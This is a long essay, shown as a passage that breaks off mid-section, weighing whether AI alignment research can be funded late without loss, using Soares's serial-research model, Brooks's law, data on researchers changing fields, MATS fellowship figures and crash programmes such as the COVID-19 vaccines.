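Learning from human preferences is the clearest success. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a model to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for another system. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They did not need a dangerous model, or even a good language model, to invent the method. OpenAI later applied it to language models, and some version of it has been a standard step in training chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

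People disagree about whether the early start made much difference. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes Christiano's own view that it became increasingly certain others would have developed the method anyway. He also thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. If so, the early work gained a few years at most. Conjecture replied that few people were working at the frontier and that they had felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so even an idea that seemed obvious could go unused. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. A small circle of people around the game *AI Dungeon* knew of it for a few years before it became widely known.

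Conjecture, however, was criticizing early alignment research for producing methods that make AI more capable and bring the danger closer. The more difference the early work on human preferences made, the more seriously one has to take this objection.

Interpretability has a more mixed record. Around 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues produced images showing what individual units in image-recognition networks respond to. Today's leading models are mostly language models with a different design, so findings about particular units in the old networks are of little direct use for them. But researchers still try to break networks down into parts that people can understand. Anthropic, which Olah helped to found, used interpretability methods to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Much of the early work's contribution was probably experienced people and a research direction, which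 Ord would count as growth and course setting.

Most of the evidence on whether debate works as an alignment method could only come once models had improved. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue against each other in front of a human judge, who might then be able to assess answers that are too difficult to check alone. AI systems could not yet argue usefully in English, so the 2018 experiment had them argue about pictures of handwritten digits instead. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%. Researchers have since tested the idea with language models, guided by the early proposal.

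Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, best supports the case for waiting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was the main center for this research, and its best-known result, from 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. The work has no obvious role in how companies train or test language models, and by 2024 the institute had made policy and public communication its priorities. The theorems remain true, so somebody may still find a use for them. But alignment researchers could have left this work until later without making the systems that companies built much worse.

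These cases don't support a uniform 90% discount. One early method became standard, though perhaps only a few years sooner than it would have otherwise, and two research programmes became more useful when better models arrived. A funder in 2015 could not easily have predicted these outcomes, which is an example of nearsightedness.

### Working close to the danger

Christiano made one of the strongest claims for late work in a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He estimated that work done closer to a catastrophe would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work, although the average gap was smaller. He expected research to become far more useful, and investment in safety to grow, as the risks became more immediate. If the danger was ten years off in 2023, a tenfold gap implies that productivity would grow by about 23% a year. That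 is close to the rate in the worked example, but it again rests on one person's judgement.

Christiano used the claim to ask whether faster AI progress had been harmful. Suppose faster progress today takes away a year now but slows later progress enough to give back half a year near the danger. If time near the danger is worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out. He thought faster progress had probably been good until about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and harmful since. Another commenter questioned whether the half-year would be regained, reporting preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies in which large advances did not slow the ones that followed.

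Companies that build the models stand to benefit from this argument. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists it among the reasons people give against slowing down, since it may seem wise to get close to building a dangerous system if safety work is best done just before someone builds one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that safety progress needed to increase relative to capability progress.

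In the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader found the remark sensible but asked which safety work he meant. In a separate reply, a reader objected that alignment might not be an engineering problem that researchers can solve just by having access to earlier systems, since AI might suddenly become much more capable for reasons nobody understands. This is a serious objection to relying on late work, because experiments on today's models are valuable to the extent that future models resemble them. After a sudden change, researchers would have results about the wrong system and little time to get new ones.

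Better tools also help capability researchers. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that even if AI speeds up both alignment and capability research, what matters is their relative speed. If a tool doubles how fast alignment researchers work but halves the time left before the deadline, they will have achieved no more by the deadline than they would have without the tool. The saving in the worked example depends on the deadline staying at year 20.

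Some people go further than Christiano and expect AI systems to do most of the important safety research in a final "crunch time", which would make present work marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that whether present work is marginal depends on how human and machine contributions combine. Suppose people have produced 10 units of understanding by the time AI systems take over the research. If the systems add 1,000 units, losing half of the human contribution reduces the total by 0.5%. If they multiply the human contribution by 100, the same loss halves the total. A late increase in human research could still make up the missing 5 units, but only if it came before AI systems took over the research, which may be well before the danger itself.

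## Research that more people cannot speed up

In the production function, a field can make up for any delay by hiring enough people. But if some research has a minimum duration, a field that starts late could miss the deadline no matter how many people it hires. In 2022, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment contains a lot of research like this, and he illustrated the danger with a toy model.

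In the model, aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each. The strands can run at the same time, but the steps within each must happen in order.

If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time. But if a project completes all 900 years of divisible work and also makes AI arrive two years sooner, researchers have only 24 years for strands that take 25. The alignment work would then not be finished in time, even though the project supplied nine-tenths of the labour. Soares was replying to people who defend research that advances both alignment and capability on the grounds that it helps alignment more.

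### What the toy model implies about late money

With $N$ people on the divisible part, and up to 180 of them useful, the minimum time in years is

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(25,\ \frac{900}{N}\right)$$

The two terms are equal when $N$ is 36. Adding the four people on the strands gives a field of 40, which finishes in 25 years. A field of 400 would also take 25 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a result from computing that *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes as a hard upper bound on the speed-up from parallel work. One person would need 1,000 years for the whole programme, so no number of people can do it more than 40 times as fast.

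Late investment can still work very well in this model, provided that four people have worked on the strands from the start. Suppose the deadline is in year 25. A funder can ignore the divisible work for 20 years, then hire 180 people for the last five, and use no more labour than a steady programme would. If nobody has worked on the strands by year 20, no budget is large enough to meet the deadline. The field's total funding would therefore be of little use in judging whether the neglect did lasting damage.

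But the 25 years are an assumption, and nobody has measured the real figure. In the earlier example, one field works steadily for 20 years and another does everything in the last five. Both have time to finish a four-year strand, and a 25-year strand is too long for either. The steady field has an advantage only on strands that take more than five years and at most 20.

### Why alignment might be serial

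Soares thinks the most serial work is the search for the right concepts, such as a theory of what minds and optimisation are. He doubts anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry without years of concentrated rethinking. One of his defenders added that alignment researchers don't yet know, even in principle, what a solution would involve. Many engineers could implement and improve a framework in parallel, but only after somebody supplies one.

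New frameworks may also need a new generation of researchers. In Soares's reading of the history of science, fields often form around slightly wrong concepts. A later generation learns enough technique from its teachers to see the problem clearly, and is young enough to try a different approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that the field could complete them in five years, however many people joined, and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

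He later added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Skilled newcomers tend to have their own idea of how to solve the problem, so they start a separate programme instead of speeding up an existing one. Ten such researchers make ten separate attempts, each at the ordinary speed.

This fits theoretical work better than experiments. Other researchers did extend early work on debate and on learning from human preferences. The field may also have been too small for good partnerships. One reader who had worked in academia guessed that two competent researchers on the same general topic have a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 chance of sharing an approach and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten people form only 45 pairs, so at those odds they would probably include no match. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which would give about 5 to 25 matches.

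Researchers who build on each other's work have to spend time keeping up with it. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community in which people must absorb the latest findings before they can add to them. In that model, knowledge advances with the square root of the number of researchers, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.5.

### Objections to the serial argument

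Critics of Soares pointed out that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be harder to do in parallel than almost any other work. Engineering is easier to divide among more people, and technology has advanced much faster in wartime. If practical methods of training and testing are good enough for AI systems up to some level of capability, the lack of theory becomes fatal only above that level.

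In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) takes limits on dividing research seriously, but he thinks a shortage of people and equipment has usually held technology back more. Ord is also doubtful, because the examples of serial work he knew from business took "a couple of years at most" and because an early start increases the risk of working on the wrong problem. Business projects may be a poor guide to basic theory, but his doubt is reasonable, since Soares's figure of 25 years isn't based on any data. Even general relativity took Einstein only about eight years, from 1907 to 1915.

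The toy model also assumes that somebody knows which four strands to start. Divisible experiments can help identify them, so delaying those experiments to focus on theory may mean spending decades on the wrong theory. A funder who does not know the right strands would have to support far more than four people to have a good chance of including all four.

One way to spend a large budget on serial work is to fund many attempts. One suggestion was to fund a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. If each of 100 teams independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

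Parallel attempts can save time if their durations vary. Suppose each attempt is equally likely to take 15 or 35 years, for an average of 25. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one takes only 15 years is 99.9%. In Soares's model, however, 25 years is the minimum, so extra attempts save no time.

Both calculations hold only if the attempts are independent. They may not be in a field that grows quickly, because a few mentors will have trained most of the newcomers. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

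### Minimum durations by type of work

Behavioural testing, or giving a model many tasks and recording what it does, is the easiest research to divide among more people. Ten times as many testers can try roughly ten times as many situations in the two weeks before a release. They cannot test the finished model before it exists, and testing how an agent behaves over a week of work takes a week unless the test environment can run faster than real time. These delays are short, so late funding can buy most of the testing that earlier funding would have bought.

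More people can speed up some interpretability research, but not all of it. Once researchers have a good method for describing the parts of a network, many people can apply it to different parts at once. Finding the method is more serial, because researchers learn from each attempt what the last one missed. A reply to Soares gave the example of first working out how to interpret transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A late programme can hire people to apply existing methods, but it may have to wait for better ones.

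Research on training methods has a minimum duration because each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step. As Trammell notes, more chips therefore allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. If each run takes three months and researchers need its result before they can design the next, four rounds take a year, however many variants the laboratory tries in each. Trying more variants may reduce the number of rounds, and researchers can shorten each round by using smaller models, though the results may not carry over to large ones.

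Researchers also need to check that a method lasts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports work on fixes for ten alignment failures but does not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such a test can start only once the fix exists and must continue until the later training is finished.

Better tools can sometimes make serial work parallel. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once. Similarly, if someone knows how to build a reliable small-scale test of a training method, an alignment funder with little time left might gain more from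 that test than from another hundred researchers.

Theory probably takes the longest however many people work on it, and its minimum duration is the hardest to estimate. Theoretical mistakes can also last a long time. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks like normal science, from conceptual research, which people mostly have to evaluate by thinking about it. A failed experiment can rule out a bad training method within weeks, but a misleading concept may guide a research programme for years before anyone abandons it.

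Observing deployed systems over long periods is the research that most clearly requires a minimum amount of time. A company with a million users may see a failure that occurs once in a million conversations within a day, but watching a million copies of a model for a month will not reveal a failure that appears only after the model has worked with the same people for a year. Late researchers can still recover some of the lost time by using old data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises this possibility for research in general. If companies keep detailed records of how their systems behave, researchers funded in 2030 can study how systems behaved in 2026. Keeping these records is a cheap precaution during years of neglect, but they cannot show how a newer system will behave over time.

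As a field grows, the work that is easy to divide among people may run out first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a version of this in which progress eventually has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. AI agents might shorten some of the steps, but they would still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Institutions may also cause part of the delay. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes forecasts in which most alignment work happens during a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, so more intelligent AI systems would not be enough.

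### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who were already productive. A larger team also has more coordinating to do, since the number of pairs of members rises from three in a team of three to ten in a team of five.

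McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, discusses an example from Brooks in which three people work for two months and then take on two more, who need a month of training. If one of the original three spends that month only on training them, and we ignore time spent on coordination, the team loses one person-month of work. It then gains two person-months every month, so it makes up the loss a month and a half after the hiring. The new staff delay the project only if it would otherwise have finished before then.

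McConnell therefore argues that Brooks's law holds only in the final phase of a project, and that managers are bad at recognising that phase. A team that thinks it is three weeks from the end may be six months away, which gives newcomers plenty of time to become useful. An alignment funder who does not know the deadline has a similar problem, but guessing wrong is worse for the funder, because a software company can usually release its product late.

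*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. With collaboration patterns held constant, doubling a team was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in output per member. The larger team would still produce 40% to 56% more in total, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 0.64. This implies somewhat stronger crowding than the conventional 0.75, but the study measured output by changes to code, which are a poor proxy for discoveries. It also compared teams of different sizes and did not isolate the effect of late hiring. Other studies of similar data have found that larger teams are more productive per person.

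Developers in these projects also produced less when more of their edits were to other people's code. Researchers who start separate programmes may therefore avoid this loss of productivity, even if they give up the chance to speed up an existing one.

Extra staff may save only a limited amount of time on a single product. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM rejects Brooks's law as folk wisdom but reports that published studies and cost models agree that adding people can shorten a well-planned software project by at most 25%. Doing 20 years of work in five would require a 75% cut. The comparison is loose because the 25% limit applies to a schedule that was already efficient, and nobody has shown that 20 years is the efficient length for a programme of alignment research. A field also consists of many projects, which can start together even if none of them can go much faster.

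Large teams also tend to be expensive. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, a study by the software-estimation company QSM of its own project data, found that large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average. But they had more defects and cost between 3 and almost 8 times the average, depending on the size of the system. Like other hurried projects, some may have hired heavily because they were already in trouble.

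Simulations suggest that adding people to a project does not always finish it sooner. In *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (2025), one person takes 377 weeks to complete 15 research and development tasks. If the tasks can run in parallel, four people take about 88 weeks, and adding more saves almost no time. *Brooks' Law Revisited* (1999) simulated late software projects and found that adding people always raised the cost, but delayed completion only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence.

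## How quickly a field can gain researchers

The manager of a late software project can usually hire from a large pool of programmers, but a small research field that suddenly receives much more money has to create most of its pool. At first, the money mainly raises the pay of people who are already qualified. Then researchers arrive from other fields, along with students and other newcomers who need training, and the field soon runs short of experienced people to supervise them.

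### Pay rises first

Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of qualified people can hardly change within a year. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee used American wage data to show that federal research funding raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that standard estimates, which ignore these pay rises, may overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30% to 50%.

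How many researchers extra money buys depends on how readily people respond to higher pay. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in $\varepsilon$% more researchers. Doubling a field's payroll then multiplies its headcount by

$$2^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

If funding doubles and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the field gets 41% more researchers, and each costs 41% more. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, it gets only 26% more researchers, and pay rises by 59%. Crowding reduces what the extra researchers produce, so with $\varepsilon$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.75, doubling the funding yields about 30% more research.

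This loss should shrink with time. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, expect higher pay to draw more talent into science in the long run, and note that scientists now move between countries more readily. But a funder who starts five years before a deadline has little time to benefit.

### What researchers lose by changing fields

The quickest way to add experienced people is to recruit them from other subjects. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured what happens to researchers' work when they change direction. For 25.8 million papers, they compared the journals each paper cites with the journals its authors had cited before. If $r$ lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and $p$ does the same for the earlier work, the size of the pivot is

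$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{r \cdot p}{|r|\,|p|}$$

The pivot is 0 if the mix of journals is unchanged and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common.

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for larger pivots appears in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

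These rates exaggerate how much a large pivot lowers the chance of a hit, because researchers who make large pivots may differ from those who stay put. Someone whose work is going badly, for instance, has more reason to leave. Taken at face value, the rates imply that a field would need more than three papers from distant newcomers to get as many hits as from one paper by an insider. The effect is much smaller when comparing papers by the same researcher, which is closer to what a funder wants to know about a person it hopes to recruit.

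The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists to a new subject for reasons unrelated to how their previous work was going. Papers on the disease attracted a great deal of attention, but those by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work also had less impact. Researchers still chose whether to move, so this was not a clean experiment, but the result makes it less likely that the whole penalty comes from struggling scientists looking for a way out.

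Citations are also an imperfect measure of what a newcomer contributes. A referee's report, The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested that the timing of rewards and changing preferences among journals might explain part of the pivot penalty. Readers may also overlook a good paper because they have never heard of its author. In alignment, citations could greatly understate or overstate a paper's value. For example, a paper showing that a popular safety method is useless could be very valuable and still get few citations.

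People who change subject at the start of their careers seem to lose less. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one American university, 38.5% of them from people moving to a new subject. Those who enrolled after an average-sized move graduated at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time than students who had stayed in their subject, but they published about as much and were cited about as often. The university had rejected most applicants, so these results describe only the switchers it thought most likely to succeed.

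Two other studies suggest that experienced scientists may also be good recruits. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that, among biomedical researchers, a given increase in specialisation was associated with about a quarter more citations per paper, but that this reward shrank as careers went on. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than average in their first 12 years and more than average later. This may be because successful scientists have more freedom to switch. But if experienced scientists do lose less by switching, a field that starts late should seriously consider recruiting senior people, who could also supervise others.

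### What it costs to make them move

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He used competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set aside money for a narrow topic, typically $2 million to $3 million for a subject such as brain tumours in children. He inferred how much grant money scientists wanted in return for changing direction by comparing those who entered with those who did not, and by looking at how far each would have had to shift their research.

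In Myers's summary, a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing their work by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Most of a grant pays for research that the funder wants anyway, so this figure is not the cost of retraining one person. It also applies to scientists who already had laboratories and could mostly choose their own topics. An alignment organisation that offers someone a job, with a salary that goes to them personally, may be able to persuade them to switch fields for much less.

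Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the cost of getting them to change direction. A generous alignment programme might benefit in the same way if it attracts people with good alternatives.

Scientists who won these grants did more work on the chosen topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. That is a poor result for a funder who wants to build a permanent field, though it may be good enough if the deadline is five years away.

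### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Then the budget almost stopped growing, and by 2007 it had lost 10.9% of its purchasing power. This is one of the best-documented cases of a research field receiving a lot of money quickly, although biomedicine was already much larger than alignment research is now.

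Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs, researchers with a doctorate who work in someone else's laboratory, rose quickly during the doubling. The number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad. Adding postdocs got more hands-on work done quickly, but it did little to increase the number of people who could direct research.

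Research output is harder to judge. The number of American biomedical publications grew steadily after 1999, without accelerating sharply, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen think a more gradual increase might have achieved more, but they stress that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. Some benefits may also have appeared only after their data ended, because a postdoc hired in 2002 might publish their main results years later.

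Part of their case for gradual growth is theoretical. They assume that disruption rises faster than the size of the change, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the yearly increase, adding 300 researchers in one year is five times as disruptive as adding 60 a year for five years. They cite several studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other investment, though the exact square is a convenient assumption.

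Most of the damage to careers came after 2003. The NIH funded about 35% of applications from experienced researchers at both the start and end of the doubling, but only 24% in 2006. For first-time applicants, the rate was 21% in 1998 and 2003 and 15% in 2006. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the same two economists wrote that the big problem with a sharp funding increase comes when it ends, because people who trained during the increase then compete for too few positions.

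The freeze made this much worse, but a surge causes some of it even if the budget never falls. Their model describes the number of researchers $K$ in year $t$ as

$$K_t = I_t + (1-\delta)K_{t-1}$$

where $I$ is the number of newcomers and $\delta$ is the share who leave each year. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the productivity constant in the production function.) Take a field of 600 people in which 5% leave each year. To grow by 120 a year until it reaches 1,200, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 174 in the fifth. To stay at 1,200, it needs only 60. Two-thirds of the openings for newcomers disappear although nobody has cut anything.

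A funding freeze would matter less for a late alignment programme than it did for the NIH if the deadline came before the money ran out. It would still hurt the people involved, and the prospect of it could slow the surge, because a researcher with a secure job elsewhere has good reason to stay there if the new field's funding may be gone in five years. A funder could make joining the field more attractive by promising in advance to reduce its support slowly.

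### Many trainees and few supervisors

The imbalance between junior and senior people already exists in alignment. Newcomers often enter through fellowships, short programmes in which they do a research project under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the available material, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. By the estimate given earlier, the field had only about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025.

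If 80% of those fellows found full-time research jobs, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, whereas a growth rate of 21% implies a gain of about 130. The headcount is incomplete and some fellows go through more than one programme, but the difference is so large that most fellows probably don't move straight into the kind of job the headcount covers.

The 80% figure comes mainly from MATS, one of the most prestigious fellowships. In an announcement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of its alumni now worked directly on AI safety or security. MATS later gave a figure of 75% on its website for everyone who had taken part before 2026. Other programmes may do worse, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out. Many MATS fellows might also have entered the field without the fellowship. MATS surveyed its alumni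 in 2025 as well, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 123 replies came disproportionately from successful and engaged people.

Fellows can start contributing quickly. The 446 MATS fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, about one for every three fellows. But becoming an independent researcher takes longer. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the programme lasts 12 weeks, and fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone who completes both has therefore had 9 to 15 months of supervised research, which is short compared with a doctorate. The Pivotal Research Fellowship in London is shorter, lasting nine weeks with extensions of up to six months.

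MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with enough money could not take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of the mentoring falls. They therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, which left fewer places where juniors could learn to work independently. The interviews also found that employers often can't tell after three months whether a fellow could work without close supervision.

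*Industrializing a small field* summarises Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because mentoring does not scale, and that funders should offer bounties for research instead. That figure is probably too high. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but at a 3% acceptance rate, they would reject 95% of qualified applicants only if about 60% of all applicants were qualified. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that selectors, rightly or wrongly, find too few applicants good enough.

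A small model shows how supervisors limit growth. Suppose each supervisor trains $s$ newcomers a year, and a share $q$ of them become supervisors after $D$ years. If nobody leaves and the number of supervisors grows at a continuous rate $r$, then

$$r = q\,s\,e^{-rD}$$

If each supervisor trains two people a year and a quarter of them become supervisors after four years, the field grows by about 24% a year. Doubling the number of trainees per supervisor raises this to 35%, provided the training does not get worse. Cutting the four years to two raises it to 33%.

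These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a shortage of supervisors could limit the field that had to fit 20 years of work into five. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, that field needed 635 researchers from the first day to match the steady field. Suppose it instead starts with 100 trained people, the same number as the steady field, and grows only as fast as its supply of supervisors allows. If it grows 24% a year, it ends the five years with about 290 people and reaches only 38% of the steady field's sum. If it grows 35% a year, it ends with about 450 people and reaches 46%.

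Good research managers could ease the limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a research manager, who helps others plan and finish projects, doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so the field could recruit managers from elsewhere. But shortages in other roles could still delay growth. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and a large new donation would increase their workload before it brought in any researchers.

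Training has also become more expensive. MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute in summer 2026, and it offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of compute for winter 2027. Most of the increase is for compute, so it reflects more expensive experiments as well as higher pay.

### How far machine-learning researchers have to move

A late alignment programme does not have to train everyone from scratch, because thousands of machine-learning researchers already know how to train models and run experiments on them. Many alignment papers appear at the same conferences as other machine-learning research and cite much of the same work. Moving into empirical alignment research would often be a small pivot by the measure Hill and colleagues used.

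That measure could miss what makes the move difficult. A researcher who has spent ten years making models more accurate may keep citing the same conferences after switching to the study of deception, but still have a poor sense of which experiments would reveal anything about a dangerous system. The people MATS interviewed considered research taste, the ability to choose and scope promising projects, perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Many technical organisations also expected people who create new research programmes to become more valuable as AI takes over routine experiments. Someone from machine learning could run those experiments immediately but might need years to develop a good research programme.

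Researchers who shifted their work within machine learning have sometimes been cited more than those who didn't. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS before deep learning, the use of large many-layered networks, came to dominate the field. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to their old ones. After 2013, an extra 10 points of similarity was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year but a citation rank about 2 percentile points lower. Previously successful researchers were slower to shift.

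These effects are modest, and the researchers who switched were moving towards the most popular subject in their field, so a move into alignment may not bring the same reward. But the study shows that the pivot penalty is not universal, and that when a field changes quickly, the expertise of people who stay put can lose value.

The growth in conference papers from outside the dedicated field also suggests that many machine-learning researchers can take up safety topics without much trouble. But few safety papers deal with scheming or control, so this growth may be weak evidence of how easily researchers could move into those subjects. Moving into agent foundations, which is mostly mathematics, would be a bigger change.

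Transfers into alignment work are probably fastest inside AI companies. MATS found that when these companies need people to build safety methods into their products, they mostly use their own engineers, who already know the code and the standards it must meet. A good safety method must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and researchers outside the companies can't study that trade-off properly. Company leaders could reassign these engineers within weeks, as long as someone can tell the engineers what to build. Each transfer would also take a person away from capability work, which might delay the deadline a little.

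An outside donor can't order these transfers and would have to persuade people to leave their jobs, often for less money. Company leaders can also reverse the transfers just as quickly when a competitor releases a better model.

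## Crash programmes that began late

Governments have several times put large sums into a scientific problem after years of spending little on it. Some of these crash programmes succeeded within a few years, while others have not met their goal after decades. They are imperfect tests of late investment because nobody ran a steady programme alongside them for comparison, but they show what money and urgency could achieve with existing knowledge.

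### COVID-19 vaccines

China shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 12 January 2020, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than eleven months later. *What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) gives the previous record as four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

Developers could move this fast because other researchers had finished most of the slow work. The vaccine consists of tiny particles of fat that carry messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule with instructions for making a protein, into cells. In 1990, researchers showed that mice injected with mRNA made the protein it encoded. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found that changing one of mRNA's building blocks prevented much of the inflammation it otherwise caused. A drug that used fat particles to deliver another kind of RNA reached the market in 2018. Research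 on SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had also identified the spike protein as the best target for a vaccine, and by 2017 researchers knew how to hold it in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Moderna designed its own mRNA vaccine within days of seeing the sequence and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March.

The failure of CureVac's vaccine suggests how much the 2005 discovery mattered. The German firm used unmodified mRNA, and its vaccine was only 48% effective, compared with about 95% for Pfizer's and Moderna's. CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants of the virus, so the missing modification may explain only part of the difference.

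*Innovation in the 21st century*, a study of Karikó's career, treats the vaccines as the product of curiosity-driven research and later market demand. In the terms of Soares's toy model, a few people had been working on the long strands for decades, often with little money. The emergency funding then paid for work that many people could do at once.

It also let developers overlap steps they usually take in turn. They started large trials before finishing small ones, and manufacturers produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Agarwal and Gaule found that American and Chinese candidates moved about two months faster than others on average, possibly because their governments offered more support early.

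The Covid-19 vaccine trials were quick because infection was common. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and had 170 cases to analyse in less than four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. That was enough to show that the vaccine prevented illness in the short term.

Agarwal and Gaule counted 1,433 new clinical trials on COVID-19 in 2020, compared with the roughly 150 they expected from the size of the market. They based that estimate on 75 other diseases, where a market twice as large goes with only about 35% more trials. Under other assumptions about the death toll and the market's effect, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the prediction. Public research institutions ran 70% of the trials, so profit was probably not the main motive.

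This effort displaced little research on other diseases. The total number of new trials rose by 38%, from just over 3,500 in 2019. Trials on other diseases fell by around 10% in the second and third quarters but had recovered by the fourth. This is encouraging for efforts to expand alignment research quickly, but medicine already had hospitals, trained staff and standard trial procedures. Alignment research has much less spare capacity of this kind.

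The number of trials is also a poor measure of how much people learned from them. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge that they paid less attention to quality. In a 2021 review of trials of COVID-19 treatments, two officials at the US Food and Drug Administration found that only about 5% of the patient groups were in randomised studies large enough to give a useful answer. Much of the extra effort was therefore duplicated or wasted, though a few large trials produced very valuable results.

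The response still came too late by the standard of equal harm. About 1.9 million people died of COVID-19 in 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Steadier funding might not have produced a finished vaccine before the pandemic, since nobody could have tested one against a virus that had not yet appeared. But more work on related viruses could have shortened the remaining steps.

### Penicillin, malaria and the atomic bomb

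During the Second World War, the American government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to pay universities and companies for military research. Its leaders thought basic research should be done before a crisis. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) quotes one of them, James Conant, on the need to use "the basic knowledge at hand".

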